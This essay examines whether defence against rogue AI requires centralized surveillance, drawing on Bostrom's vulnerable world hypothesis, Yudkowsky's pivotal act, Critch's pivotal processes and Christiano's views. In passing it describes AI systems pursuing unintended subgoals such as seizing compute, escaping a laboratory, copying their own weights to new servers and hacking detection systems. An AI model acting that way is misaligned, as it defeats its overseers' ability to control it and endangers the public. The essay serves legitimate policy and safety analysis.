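# Whether defending against rogue AI requires centralized surveillance and control

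## The question and the argument behind it

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of everyone entitled to direct it, or one that someone has released to do mass harm. People who study the danger disagree about what defending against it requires. Some think a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, so safety requires global monitoring, control of the hardware AI runs on, or one decisive act by whoever gets powerful AI first. Others expect many independent defenders with good tools to contain the threat, and they consider an authority able to stop every dangerous system a worse danger than rogue AI.

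The threat has three possible origins. First, a developer can lose control of a system it meant to control. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes armies building AI agents for cyberwar and companies competing for market share, both of which may get stronger systems by giving them more autonomy. Such a system pursues its assigned goal through subgoals its makers didn't choose, and a subgoal like acquiring more computing power could do enormous unintended damage. Second, a person can deliberately build or release a dangerous system. Bengio argues that once the method is public, one or a few people bent on genocide are enough to do this. Third, a person can keep control of an AI system and use it for mass harm, for instance to design a pathogen. Because the AI obeys its user in this third case, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses malicious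 actors separately and uses the term "rogue AI" only for loss of control.

A rogue AI's origin matters because the remedies differ. A reliable method of making AI do what its developer intends would prevent many escapes, but it would not stop a developer who intends harm. Bengio concedes that even if researchers learned to build safe superintelligent systems, it is unclear how anyone would keep others from building unsafe ones. The origin may matter less to military planners than the adversary they face. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats a rogue AI as a new class of threat actor that could combine human or superhuman thinking with the speed and reach of software, whereas defence planning has traditionally dealt only with human opponents.

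### Making a model and running it

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), modify it or adapt it to new uses. Training sets the weights, and inference is running the finished model. Both use compute, or processing power, which analysts count in chips or in FLOP (arithmetic operations).

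Training takes far more chips than running a model because the developer must run a vast body of data through the model and adjust the weights repeatedly, which only thousands of chips working together can do in a reasonable time. Running the model requires only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and calculate each answer. Peter Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), while running it takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

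An inspector who wants to stop a dangerous model before it exists has a few very large sites to check, but one who starts after its release has to look almost everywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall published weights, and estimates that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards on released weights fairly easily, and that prevention alone is not enough once the weights are public. Unpublished models also pose a problem, because ordinary training scatters copies and saved checkpoints over many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He concludes that governments should stop dangerous training runs rather than try to contain the resulting models.

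That conclusion depends on a gap between training and inference that Barnett describes as a feature of current methods. Some models become more capable when they run for longer. If the dangerous uses need a lot of inference, they may be feasible only in large data centres, where an inspector could still find them.

### Who decides, what they watch, and how much force they use

The phrase "centralized surveillance and control" combines three things that can vary separately. The first is who decides, which could be one government, a few governments acting together, or each company for itself. The second is what they monitor, which could be chips, networks, pathogens or people. The third is how forcefully they enforce their decisions, which could range from refusing a licence to launching a military strike.

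Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe an arrangement that relies heavily on force but has very little central authority. In their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, states hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them, with no one governing the whole. Surveillance is narrow but must be precise, and the scenario largely depends on AI projects being secure enough to keep out terrorists while remaining open enough for rival states to see inside. A proposal in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, relies on more central control and less force. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody would need to own a synthesis machine. These companies would have a great deal of control over one activity, which they would ordinarily enforce by declining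 orders.

Most serious proposals mix different kinds and degrees of control. Under Barnett's regime, states would jointly ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips. Ordinary users could keep running existing models. The regime would also restrict research that would weaken the ban, possibly with regular interviews of researchers, and Barnett thinks military force might be necessary in extreme cases. Bostrom distinguishes preventive policing, which is surveillance and interception good enough to stop almost any individual before they commit a forbidden act, from global governance, which is the ability to settle problems between states. A government could police its own population perfectly and still have no influence over a laboratory abroad.

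### Five premises

The case for central control, meaning a single authority or a few acting together who can decide who may build or run powerful AI and can enforce the decision, comes down to five premises:

1. Many actors will be able to build dangerous AI.
2. One success may be enough for irreversible catastrophe.
3. Distributed defenders (many independent actors who harden, detect and respond, with no single authority in charge) cannot stop every attempt.
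4. So somebody must prevent dangerous systems everywhere.
5. Prevention everywhere needs pervasive monitoring and an authority to enforce it.

Bostrom gave the argument its general form, which covers any technology that puts mass destruction within easy reach. One of his imagined cases shows how much the argument depends on the second premise. In it, five semi-skilled people working for a year can produce a biological agent that kills billions with a single release. Making the agent is not especially easy, but only one group anywhere has to succeed, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably last no more than a few years.

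The two camps disagree most about the third premise, that distributed defenders will let something through. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) observe that defenders have to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. Layers of imperfect protection can add up to strong protection, but they help little if victory in a single field, such as control of one weapon of mass destruction, is enough for a takeover. Lawful defenders also face limits that an attacker ignores. A security company may have few legal options outside its clients' servers, and police can act only after a crime and inside their own borders. But lawful defenders also have money, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. The essay relies on thought experiments because there is no history to draw on, and it concludes that the balance remains uncertain.

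People who trust distributed defence reject that third premise because they think the spread of AI equips more defenders as well as more attackers. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio accepts part of this, saying that a large and varied set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help against a rogue one. But he worries that somebody could find an algorithmic improvement and suddenly have a system far more capable than all the others, before the defenders have anything to match it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly one system could pull ahead. Barnett and Scher have a different objection, that some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

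Others part from the argument elsewhere:

- Anyone who expects frontier training to stay too expensive for all but a few organizations rejects the first premise, that many actors will be able to build dangerous AI. Falling training costs count against them.
- Advocates of chip controls accept the need for prevention but deny that it takes pervasive monitoring. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contends that great powers can keep catastrophic capabilities from rogue actors through export controls, information security and safeguards on AI systems, which is a long way from watching every citizen.
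- Advocates of a pivotal act (a single action, usually using powerful AI, that permanently stops others from building dangerous AI) also accept the need for prevention. They deny that it must come from a standing system of surveillance under an agreed authority.

People who think central control is the greater danger can still accept all five premises. The premises describe what prevention would require. To conclude that anyone should build a central authority, one must also judge that it would be less dangerous than the systems it is meant to stop. Bostrom says his considerations do not settle whether more surveillance or a more unified world order is desirable. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour an internationally coordinated halt. They rate the risk of loss of control, misuse and war under a halt as low, but the risk of bad lock-in, which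 includes a stable global dictatorship, as medium. These ratings are their own judgement, but the medium rating carries more weight because it comes from advocates of a halt.

### The arithmetic

The first three premises have a quantitative core. Suppose that n actors each have a chance p of releasing a dangerous system in a given year, and that defenders stop a share s of all attempts. A given actor then succeeds with probability p(1 − s). The probability that all n fail to get through is (1 − p(1 − s))^n, so the chance of at least one success in the year is

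1 − (1 − p(1 − s))^n

The following figures take p as 1%. They are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or s for rogue AI.

| Number of actors | Yearly chance of at least one success if defenders stop 90% | Share defenders must stop to hold that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1% | 90% |
| 100 | about 10% | 99% |
| 1,000 | about 63% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99.99% |

Even a 1% yearly risk compounds to a 50% chance in about 69 years. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied the same mathematics to engineered microbes. He gives the probability that a civilization survives y years as (1 − P)^(Ey), where E is the number of entities able to end it and P is the yearly chance that each one does. He treats better defence as a reduction in E rather than as a separate term. With 3,000 capable biologists and a yearly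 chance of one in a million each, the median survival time is 231 years, according to Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. With 30,000 biologists, it falls to 23 years.

As long as p is small, the result depends almost entirely on n × p × (1 − s), the expected number of successes a year. Cutting the number of actors to a tenth therefore reduces the risk as much as making each of them a tenth as likely to try, or letting a tenth as many attempts through. The formula shows how effective central control or better defence would have to be, but it is not a reason to prefer either. A modest restriction can achieve very little when the danger is already widespread. Bengio estimates that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe by almost as much, which is right when the starting risk is small. In the table, where the starting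 risk is high, a thousandfold cut from 10,000 actors to ten reduces the yearly chance only about a hundredfold, and a cut to 1,000 actors still leaves it at 63%.

The calculation depends on three assumptions, one of which is independence. Actors who run copies of the same model share its flaws, and defenders who buy the same tools share their weaknesses. Suppose "90% stopped" means that defences work perfectly in nine years out of ten and fail completely in the tenth. With 10,000 actors, the yearly chance of a success then drops from near certainty to about 10%, but in the bad year about a hundred attempts succeed together, and adding more defenders with the same tools doesn't help. Imitation, in contrast, raises the chance of a success. Bostrom expects that a first attack would give other people the idea, so that p rises after every success.

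The formula also treats all actors as equal. Sotos shows that this is less limiting than it looks, because an entity three times as dangerous as the norm can count as three. By that count, a malevolent superintelligence with a 5% yearly chance of ending civilization equals 50,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance. The conversion fails for an actor who is certain to try. Against defenders who stop 90% of attempts, one such actor alone creates a 10% chance of disaster, ten times as much as the ten ordinary actors in the table, and defenders probably stop the most determined attackers least often. If most of the danger lies with a few actors and someone can identify them in advance, an authority could watch only those few, but if nobody can identify them, it would still have to watch everyone.

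The argument also depends on the assumption that one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. With 10,000 actors and 90% of attempts stopped, the expected number of successes is ten a year. If a catastrophe required twenty successes in the same year, its yearly chance would be about 0.3%. Defenders may also be able to prevent a catastrophe after a release. Sotos points out that even a brilliant machine might need physical things that do not exist yet, such as seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, and that people could frustrate its plan while it waits for them. Attempts halted at that stage count toward s, as do those blocked at the outset. The assumption is most plausible for things that multiply after release, like a pathogen or a model able to copy its own weights to new servers, and least plausible for attacks that somebody has to carry out one city at a time.

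## The case for preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" makes the best-known argument that safety may require worldwide surveillance. It is about technology in general and mentions advanced AI only in passing. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a ball can't be put back once it is drawn.

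Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. This scenario differs from real history only in a fact of physics that nobody knew in advance. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some and have to live without the rest. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and the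 police execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make it extremely likely that civilization is devastated, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

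1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states think their vital security is at stake.
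3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This is far short of extinction, but 15% is more than double the combined share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu. He chose a threshold at which even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept them as the lesser evil. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

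### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a technology could devastate civilization by who causes the damage and why. The last column of the table applies his types to rogue AI, but only the Type-2a entry in that column comes from him.

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example | Similar case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will carry it out | Easy nukes | Someone releases a dangerous system on purpose, or uses one to make a pathogen |
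| Type-2a | A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do so | A nuclear "safe first strike" | Competing developers launch systems before they are safe |
| Type-2b | Very many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | "Worse global warming" | Thousands of firms each hand a little more control to AI that they can't oversee |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and well-coordinated people use it by mistake | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that destroys the planet | Developers under no competitive pressure wrongly judge a system safe |

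The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to count as a Type-1 vulnerability. A pathogen that could kill billions would count even if making it took a five-person team a year. If the same work produced only one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count.

The distinction between accident and competition matters most for AI. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of ignition, which only ten more years of study could resolve. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. Bostrom calls this a Type-2a vulnerability, because rivalry would drive people to take a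 risk that none of them wanted. In a note he puts a race to build superintelligence in the same class. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless developer.

A developer who loses control of a system in a race presents a Type-2a problem, while a person who releases one to kill people presents a Type-1 problem. Bostrom proposes different remedies for the two.

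### Restricting technology and changing motives

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He thinks the first two can help but would not be enough on their own.

Stopping all technological development would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and Bostrom would count the resulting permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because cheaper enrichment makes bombs easier to build and saves little on nuclear power. But this policy mostly delays the danger, and doesn't solve the problem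 if attack still has the advantage over defence once both technologies are mature.

Changing motives fails in Type-1 cases because a few remaining attackers are enough. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%. In the formula for the yearly chance of a successful attack, halving the number of actors roughly halves a small risk. Bostrom's estimate is lower because it accounts for uncertainty about how destructive the weapon would be. A new technology might let one person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere in a range of several orders of magnitude. Over most of that range, the residual is either far larger than necessary or far too small, so halving it changes nothing. Halving a number moves it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three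 orders and 5% of a range of six.

Changing actors' motives is more promising in Type-2a cases, where only a few actors matter. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

He also considers narrower measures. Censorship is at best a stopgap, because others can rediscover what the censor hides. Deterrence does not work on people who accept their own destruction. Restricting access to materials and equipment works well against some threats, but not when the ingredients are needed throughout the economy or already everywhere, like glass.

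### Preventive policing and the freedom tag

Suppose somebody publishes an easy way to destroy a city, using ingredients that are available everywhere. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would carry out such an attack and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that means over 8,000 people. Governments could not keep the materials from them, so they would have to catch each one between the start of preparations and the attack. Since nobody knows who these people are, the police would have to be able to watch everyone.

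Bostrom illustrates what this could involve with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. When it finds something suspicious, it passes the feed to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and machines and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how else such a system could be used.

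Bostrom calculates that if the cost falls to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be continuously monitored for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what the tags would cost, so the calculation shows only that expense might not be the obstacle. Bostrom adds that the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes, provided it works as advertised.

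Bostrom doubts that a government would have time to build such a system after a threat appears. Building it would take many years, and the government might have only days of warning if a blogger explained how anyone could turn a new laboratory result into a weapon. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this would create a ready-made tool for totalitarian rule, and suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate.

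### Global governance

Domestic surveillance does little about a Type-2a vulnerability, where the dangerous actors are the states themselves. It may even make matters worse because, as Bostrom points out, the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own populations. Two states that each fear a first strike by the other would be safer if both disarmed, but neither can safely disarm alone. An authority above them could order both to disarm, and could inspect them as intrusively as necessary.

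Some Type-1 cases would also require global governance. If a single pathogen release can kill billions, a state that declines to police its citizens endangers everyone else, even if it declines out of respect for their privacy. Every state would then have to adopt preventive policing, and somebody would have to compel those that refuse.

This argument supports governance that is strong but narrow. It must be able to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate races to develop technologies that could be black balls, and stop states from ruining shared resources in the worst cases. On many other issues, it need not make states cooperate.

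### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom offers the hypothesis as a reason for surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to its probability, to be weighed against other reasons. He names several downsides, including that surveillance could help despots resist rebellion and that a captured world government might end political progress, but does not say whether they outweigh the benefits. Critics sometimes treat the freedom tag as his policy, encouraged by a much-quoted sentence in which he calls it unacceptable for even a single state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens. That sentence concerns a world in which one malicious act could start a pandemic that kills billions, and it allows for any other mechanism that would prevent misuse just as reliably.

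The misreading has some basis, though. The paper's opening summary includes the claim, with little qualification, that a general capacity to deal with inventions that democratize mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The paper also has much more on why the world might need such a system than on what could go wrong with it, which may make the system look better than a full comparison would.

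### Whether the world is vulnerable

No experiment could settle whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen observes that it concerns all possible future technologies, and that how destructive each one is depends on what else exists at the time. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. Even inventing a cheap doomsday device would not show that its discovery was nearly inevitable. Nielsen still thinks evidence can make the hypothesis more or less plausible. He counts nuclear weapons and pandemics in its favour, because people had little reason to suspect either before they understood the science.

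Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He believed something like this for most of his life and now doubts it. He doesn't intend it as the exact opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, and both could be true. If some technology would by default kill a fifth of humanity and leave the rest to rebuild, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's standard and friendly by Nielsen's. Someone who rejects Bostrom's conclusion because civilization would survive is therefore disputing how much damage would justify preventive policing and global governance.

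The strongest evidence for a friendly world is that people have survived an enormous number of inventions. This suggests that black balls are rare, but one would be enough to confirm the hypothesis. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, one of them could start a blaze that fed on the atmosphere and crossed the planet. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A long safe record is weak evidence about dangers that people can reach only through new understanding. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable to anything like easy nukes, and warns against relying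 too much on governance.

Another objection is that dangerous technologies may have antidotes. Cheap vaccines and good protective equipment could make an engineered virus survivable without anyone watching the laboratories, and faster research would find them sooner. Bostrom can answer that a technology with an affordable antidote in place no longer devastates civilization by default, so it isn't a Type-1 vulnerability. That is correct, but then the need for policing follows largely from his definition, and it remains open whether any real technology fits it. A further problem with the objection is that a vaccine protects nobody until people have manufactured and distributed it, and an attacker may need to use a weapon only once.

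Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to a safe-first-strike problem "becomes trivial", because the authority would forbid the destructive use. Calling the governance "effective" assumes that the authority would choose to use its power this way. Governments with ample power to fix a problem often leave it alone because a well-organized group profits from it, as with wasteful farm subsidies, and a world authority could do the same.

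Bostrom also says little about who the apocalyptic residual are. Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, proposes reducing their number and mapping possible technologies so that people can see where the black balls lie. Ćirković, an astronomer, names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He suggests that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual. If so, expanding surveillance could increase the residual's size.

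Ćirković's evidence is thin, consisting of a novel and the general literature on totalitarianism. The effect may also be small. By Bostrom's reckoning, halving the residual removes only 5 or 10% of Type-1 risk, so doubling it should add about as much. That weakens Ćirković's warning and his proposal to deradicalize people equally. He presents both of his ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies and accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

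### Whether AI requires either

Bostrom concludes that preventive policing and global governance together "would be sufficient to stabilize most vulnerabilities". He also argues that a *general* ability to cope with black balls requires both, because nobody knows which technology will turn out to be one. Neither claim implies that defending against AI requires both. AI is already a suspected black ball, so people can identify what is needed to build it and guard those inputs. Bostrom suggests starting with the fields where black balls look most likely. For biotechnology, his examples include tracking key equipment and vetting its buyers.

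For the Type-1 version of rogue AI, the need for universal surveillance depends on whether the ingredients are scarce and traceable, like uranium, or commonplace, like glass. While frontier training still needs thousands of chips that a government can find and count, controlling those chips can provide much of the protection that the freedom tag is meant to provide. Once dangerous weights are public, the situation is closer to "easy nukes", and the remaining options are countermeasures or monitoring a very large number of people. The argument for universal surveillance is therefore strongest where earlier controls have already failed.

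Even then, the freedom tag is poorly suited to defending against rogue AI. It is meant to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, but training a powerful model is legal and profitable, and a developer who loses control of one may have done nothing that an officer would find suspicious. Bostrom says that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see what people type and what their screens show. But a rogue AI running by itself on a distant server has no keyboard or screen for a tag to record. The tags might catch a person about to release such a system, but they would do little to stop one from escaping a lawful laboratory or to contain it once it was loose.

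The Type-2a version better supports Bostrom's second remedy. A developer who fears that a rival will launch first can't make the race safe just by being careful, and neither can a state that regulates only its own companies. All the leading competitors have to be bound by the same rules. While they are few, a handful of governments could do this through an agreement with inspections limited to AI, which is much less than a world government. The rules could also be imposed without agreement. Bostrom notes that, for his hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

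## The case for a pivotal act

The idea behind a pivotal act is that whoever builds powerful AI first might be strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

Yudkowsky's original definition of a pivotal act covers more than stopping rivals. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers once used "pivotal" for catastrophes too, but by late 2021 they reserved it for good events that secure a good outcome or make one much more likely. Yudkowsky made the definition strict so that people couldn't call their work pivotal just because it might help a little. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50%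 to 51% would be highly desirable but would not count.

The definition of a pivotal act doesn't require force. In one example, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and simulates them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that in one month they would have over 800 years to work out how to make AI safe. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many people equate a pivotal act with using AI to take over the world. In the debate about rogue AI, the term usually means an act that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI, and the main controversy is over doing this by force.

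### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky sets out his reasoning in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Most of the essay is about how hard alignment is, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and Yudkowsky expects it to far exceed human ability.

He first argues that time is limited. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker actors. If the most powerful developers all hold back, they only delay this, unless both hardware and software progress stop worldwide.

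A careful developer therefore can't protect the world just by making its own AI safe. Yudkowsky says that a sponge is very safe, but that building one wouldn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. While only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it to stop the others from destroying the world.

Yudkowsky thinks no AI that is too weak to be dangerous could stop a developer's rivals. The rivals don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the developer. If people could already stop them, nobody would need to wait for AI. The AI must therefore do things its makers could not have worked out, and an AI that capable could also kill everyone unless its design successfully prevented that. Its makers couldn't rehearse the act, because other people would notice a failed attempt.

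The claim about weak AI is the least well-supported step in the argument. Yudkowsky's main evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and nobody has named one. That doesn't rule out an AI that makes some ordinary task much easier, such as securing software or gathering evidence that persuades governments. He dismisses using a language model to improve public debate because, even if that stopped one company, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later.

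### Why "burn all GPUs" is a placeholder

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to have an AI "burn all GPUs" by building nanomachines that find and destroy the world's AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this. The nanomachines would have to operate in a very complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align, and he thinks a slightly less powerful act would be enough. He uses the example to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be and to test alignment proposals. In his view, a method that could not align an AI capable of shutting down all the GPUs does not solve the problem.

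He also chose it because he could honestly disown it. He believes every known pivotal act is outside the range of policies the public would consider, and expects that to remain true. But without knowing which act he has in mind, nobody can judge whether it would work or how much harm it would do.

### One act instead of permanent policing

Unlike Bostrom's preventive policing, which would have to work every day for as long as the danger lasted, a pivotal act would happen once. If it succeeded, nobody would need to watch every laboratory or citizen. But one company or government would make an irreversible decision for everyone, and would need overwhelming power to carry it out.

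A single act may not be enough. After an AI had burned all the chips, people would still know how to make them and could rebuild the factories. The developer would then have to repeat the act, guard against new chips, or use the time to find a lasting solution. One commenter on Critch's posts, discussed next, suggests a less destructive act: running thousands of very fast copies of the best human thinkers, who would track AI progress around the world and intervene before anything dangerous happened. This would spare the chips but bring back continuous surveillance.

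### How a plan could make the race worse

Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argues that an AI company planning to shut down all its rivals does harm long before it acts. The company must hire people willing to hack competitors, destroy their hardware or threaten them. Other institutions will distrust it, and its own staff may start to distrust one another. As employees leave, rivals will learn of the plan and fear for their property and physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. If the company does get powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop them.

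*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* uses a simple game to show how this could happen. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. Racing leads to catastrophe with probability p. Both developers value catastrophe at −1 and the status quo at 0. If there is no catastrophe, the first to build a friendly AI gets u₁ and the other gets u₂, which is smaller and can be negative. The winner immediately controls all other AI development, so the world runs the risk only once.

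For illustration, suppose p is 20%, u₁ is 0.5, u₂ is −0.5, and two racers are equally likely to win. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −0.6 |
| Developer races | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both race than if neither does. Suppose instead that the winner would leave the loser alone, so that winning is worth only 0.2 and losing 0.1. Racing against a rival who holds back then yields −0.04, so neither has a reason to start, though each would still race if it expected the other to. This second calculation leaves out the danger a pivotal act is meant to remove, that the loser carries on and runs the risk again. The game therefore supports Critch's point about incentives, but it doesn't show that renouncing the act makes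 the world safer overall.

Critch also denies that the first developer has to act alone. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that someone will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it. But he argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who can then help bring in regulation. He even wants humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI loose on the internet, but he objects to AI developers planning to do it themselves.

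A commenter on Critch's post replied that people favour unilateral acts because they are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, not because they have made a logical mistake. Saying that the problem is the United Nations' job doesn't help if nobody can convince the UN to care about the danger.

### Pivotal processes

Critch proposes pursuing the same goal through many institutions instead of one. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he imagines an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed parts of it. Critch thinks a process is safer because it changes the world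 piece by piece, and more practical because it doesn't alarm everyone as one group's secret plan would. He doesn't predict that humanity will solve the coordination problems involved.

Replying to Critch, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He thinks the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. Other commenters said that a rogue AI could probably hack any system complex enough to detect it, and that a false alarm might lead to an attack on equipment in another country.

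These problems show that sharing a decision among many parties doesn't necessarily reduce surveillance or force. Critch's immune system would have to monitor the world's computers permanently, and states would still have to decide what to do about any country that stayed out. But Critch offered it only as a simplified example, so the problems don't refute pivotal processes in general.

Another commenter questioned Critch's claim that a process is safer. A careful developer that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but it may fail to prevent one caused by a careless developer. The commenter also objected to stigmatizing the idea of a pivotal act. If one turns out to be necessary, people who have discussed it openly for years will probably plan it better than people who have to improvise.

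### Many smaller contributions

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the search for one decisive act is misguided. He shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thinks powerful AI could well disempower humanity irreversibly, and the response to COVID-19 reduced his confidence that governments would cope. But he expects AI to improve gradually, so that by the time an AI could easily overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would already have transformed research or killed people in less exotic ways.

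Those earlier systems could reduce the danger even if no single act were pivotal. They could speed up alignment research and produce convincing evidence of the risk. They could also use up the "free energy" that a rogue AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, each server that defenders secure leaves one fewer for a rogue AI to take over. Such contributions either make each actor less likely to release a dangerous system or help defenders stop more attempts. An advocate of a pivotal act can answer that these improvements would have to keep pace with the growing number of actors.

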